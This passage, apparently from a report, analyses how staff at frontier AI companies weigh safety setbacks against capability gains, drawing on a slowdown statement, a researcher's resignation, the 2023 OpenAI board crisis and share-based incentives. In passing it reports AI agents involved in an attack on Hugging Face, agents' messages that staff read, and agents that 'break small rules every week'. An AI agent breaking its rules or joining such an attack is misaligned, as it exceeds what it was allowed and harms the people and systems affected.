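"Pacing the Frontier" committed its signers to much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Someone who wanted development to continue at full speed for now could sign it. The share of staff who signed depends on which employees one counts. If these companies employed 10,000 people who work on AI, 1,200 signers would be 12% of them, but the share would be nearer 1% if one included all of Meta's other employees. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Collecting so many signatures takes time, so the attack may have added signers without having prompted the statement.

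Coxon trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, reportedly before his shares vested. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

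Coxon resigned after a summer of incidents and the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but his warning was mostly about what AI would soon be able to do. He feared systems that could "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". An investor might call the second a capability gain. For people who share Coxon's fears, an advance can be bad news, so it may not make sense to ask whether they react more to setbacks than to gains.

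Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But he did not resign with Coxon. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that week that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

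### Three readings of the 2023 letter

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days of his dismissal. Some people interpret the employees' threat as choosing fast progress over safety, because several of the directors who dismissed Altman were known for their concern about AI risk.

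Loyalty is one explanation for the signatures, since staff had worked with Altman for years. The board had given them almost no reasons for dismissing him, and colleagues were signing in public. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed and said he regretted what he had done.

Money is another possible explanation for the signatures, but it can't explain all of them. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. At most 70 employees did not sign. If a fifth of the staff, or 154 people, owned too few shares to care about the sale, at least 84 of them signed anyway.

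The signers may also have judged that the technology would be safer with a working OpenAI than with a ruined one whose staff had moved to Microsoft. They accused the board of undermining the company's mission, which fits this reading, but people who were mainly worried about their shares also had good reason to say so.

The letter OpenAI staff signed in November 2023 is poor evidence of how they weigh safety setbacks against capability gains, because neither prompted it. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Sam Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The staff had not heard her account when they signed, and some might have decided differently if they had.

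### Why staff may react differently from outsiders

Employees often know about a failure or an advance before it becomes public. Those who had tested Astra learned nothing from its launch, and those who had read the agents' messages in May learned little from OpenAI's admission in July. A survey of staff just before and after an announcement would therefore find a small reaction even if they cared a great deal about the news. But some employees know more than others, as OpenAI's confusion over the message board showed, so many may have been as surprised as the public.

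Shares give staff a reason to dislike delay. As a rough example, an employee with unvested shares worth $3 million would lose about $270,000 if a year's pause for the whole industry lowered their value by 9%, as in the earlier calculation for Nvidia. If removing one percentage point of risk to her own life is worth $100,000, as the official US value of a life implies, she should support the pause if it lowers her risk of dying by at least 2.7 points. An employee who believes the risk is 10% could easily expect that much from a year of safety research, while one who believes it is 1% could not.

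Resigning is a much worse trade. She would lose all $3 million, and at the same rate that would be worthwhile only if her departure cut the risk by 30 percentage points. One person's departure will hardly change it. So an employee can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still not resign. This may be why 1,200 people signed a letter about slowing down, while resignations like Coxon's are rare enough to make the news.

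*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way round this problem. Researchers at the leading companies would pledge to walk out together once a set condition was met, so no one would give up a job for nothing. The OpenAI letter of 2023 worked similarly, since the signers threatened to leave as a group and had somewhere else to work. An international walkout would be harder to organise, and the proposal raises the question of whether Chinese researchers would be less willing or able to join.

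Wealth could also make staff more careful, since Jones's model implies that richer people should accept less risk of extinction. Once employees sell their shares, they keep the wealth but no longer profit from speed. If staff favour speed because they own shares, they should become more cautious after selling. Anthropic's stock market listing will eventually make this testable.

Resignations complicate any comparison of staff opinion before and after an incident. At a hypothetical company, 300 of 1,000 employees are very worried about AI. After a serious incident, another 100 become very worried, but 150 of the 400 worried employees resign. A survey would now show 250 worried people out of 850, or 29%, compared with 30% before. Concern would seem to have fallen slightly, although the incident alarmed 100 people and reassured nobody. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to keep surveying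 people after they leave.

People who fear AI may never apply to a company that builds it, which would make the staff more optimistic than other researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But some people join because they are worried. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of what she said because the company pays her.

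Daily work with AI may also change how staff react to setbacks and advances. An engineer who sees agents break small rules every week may come to see this as normal, as space shuttle engineers did with damaged seals. Similarly, someone who has used an unreleased model for months may find its launch unremarkable. If familiarity dulled both reactions equally, staff would seem calmer than the public without being any more inclined to favour progress over safety.
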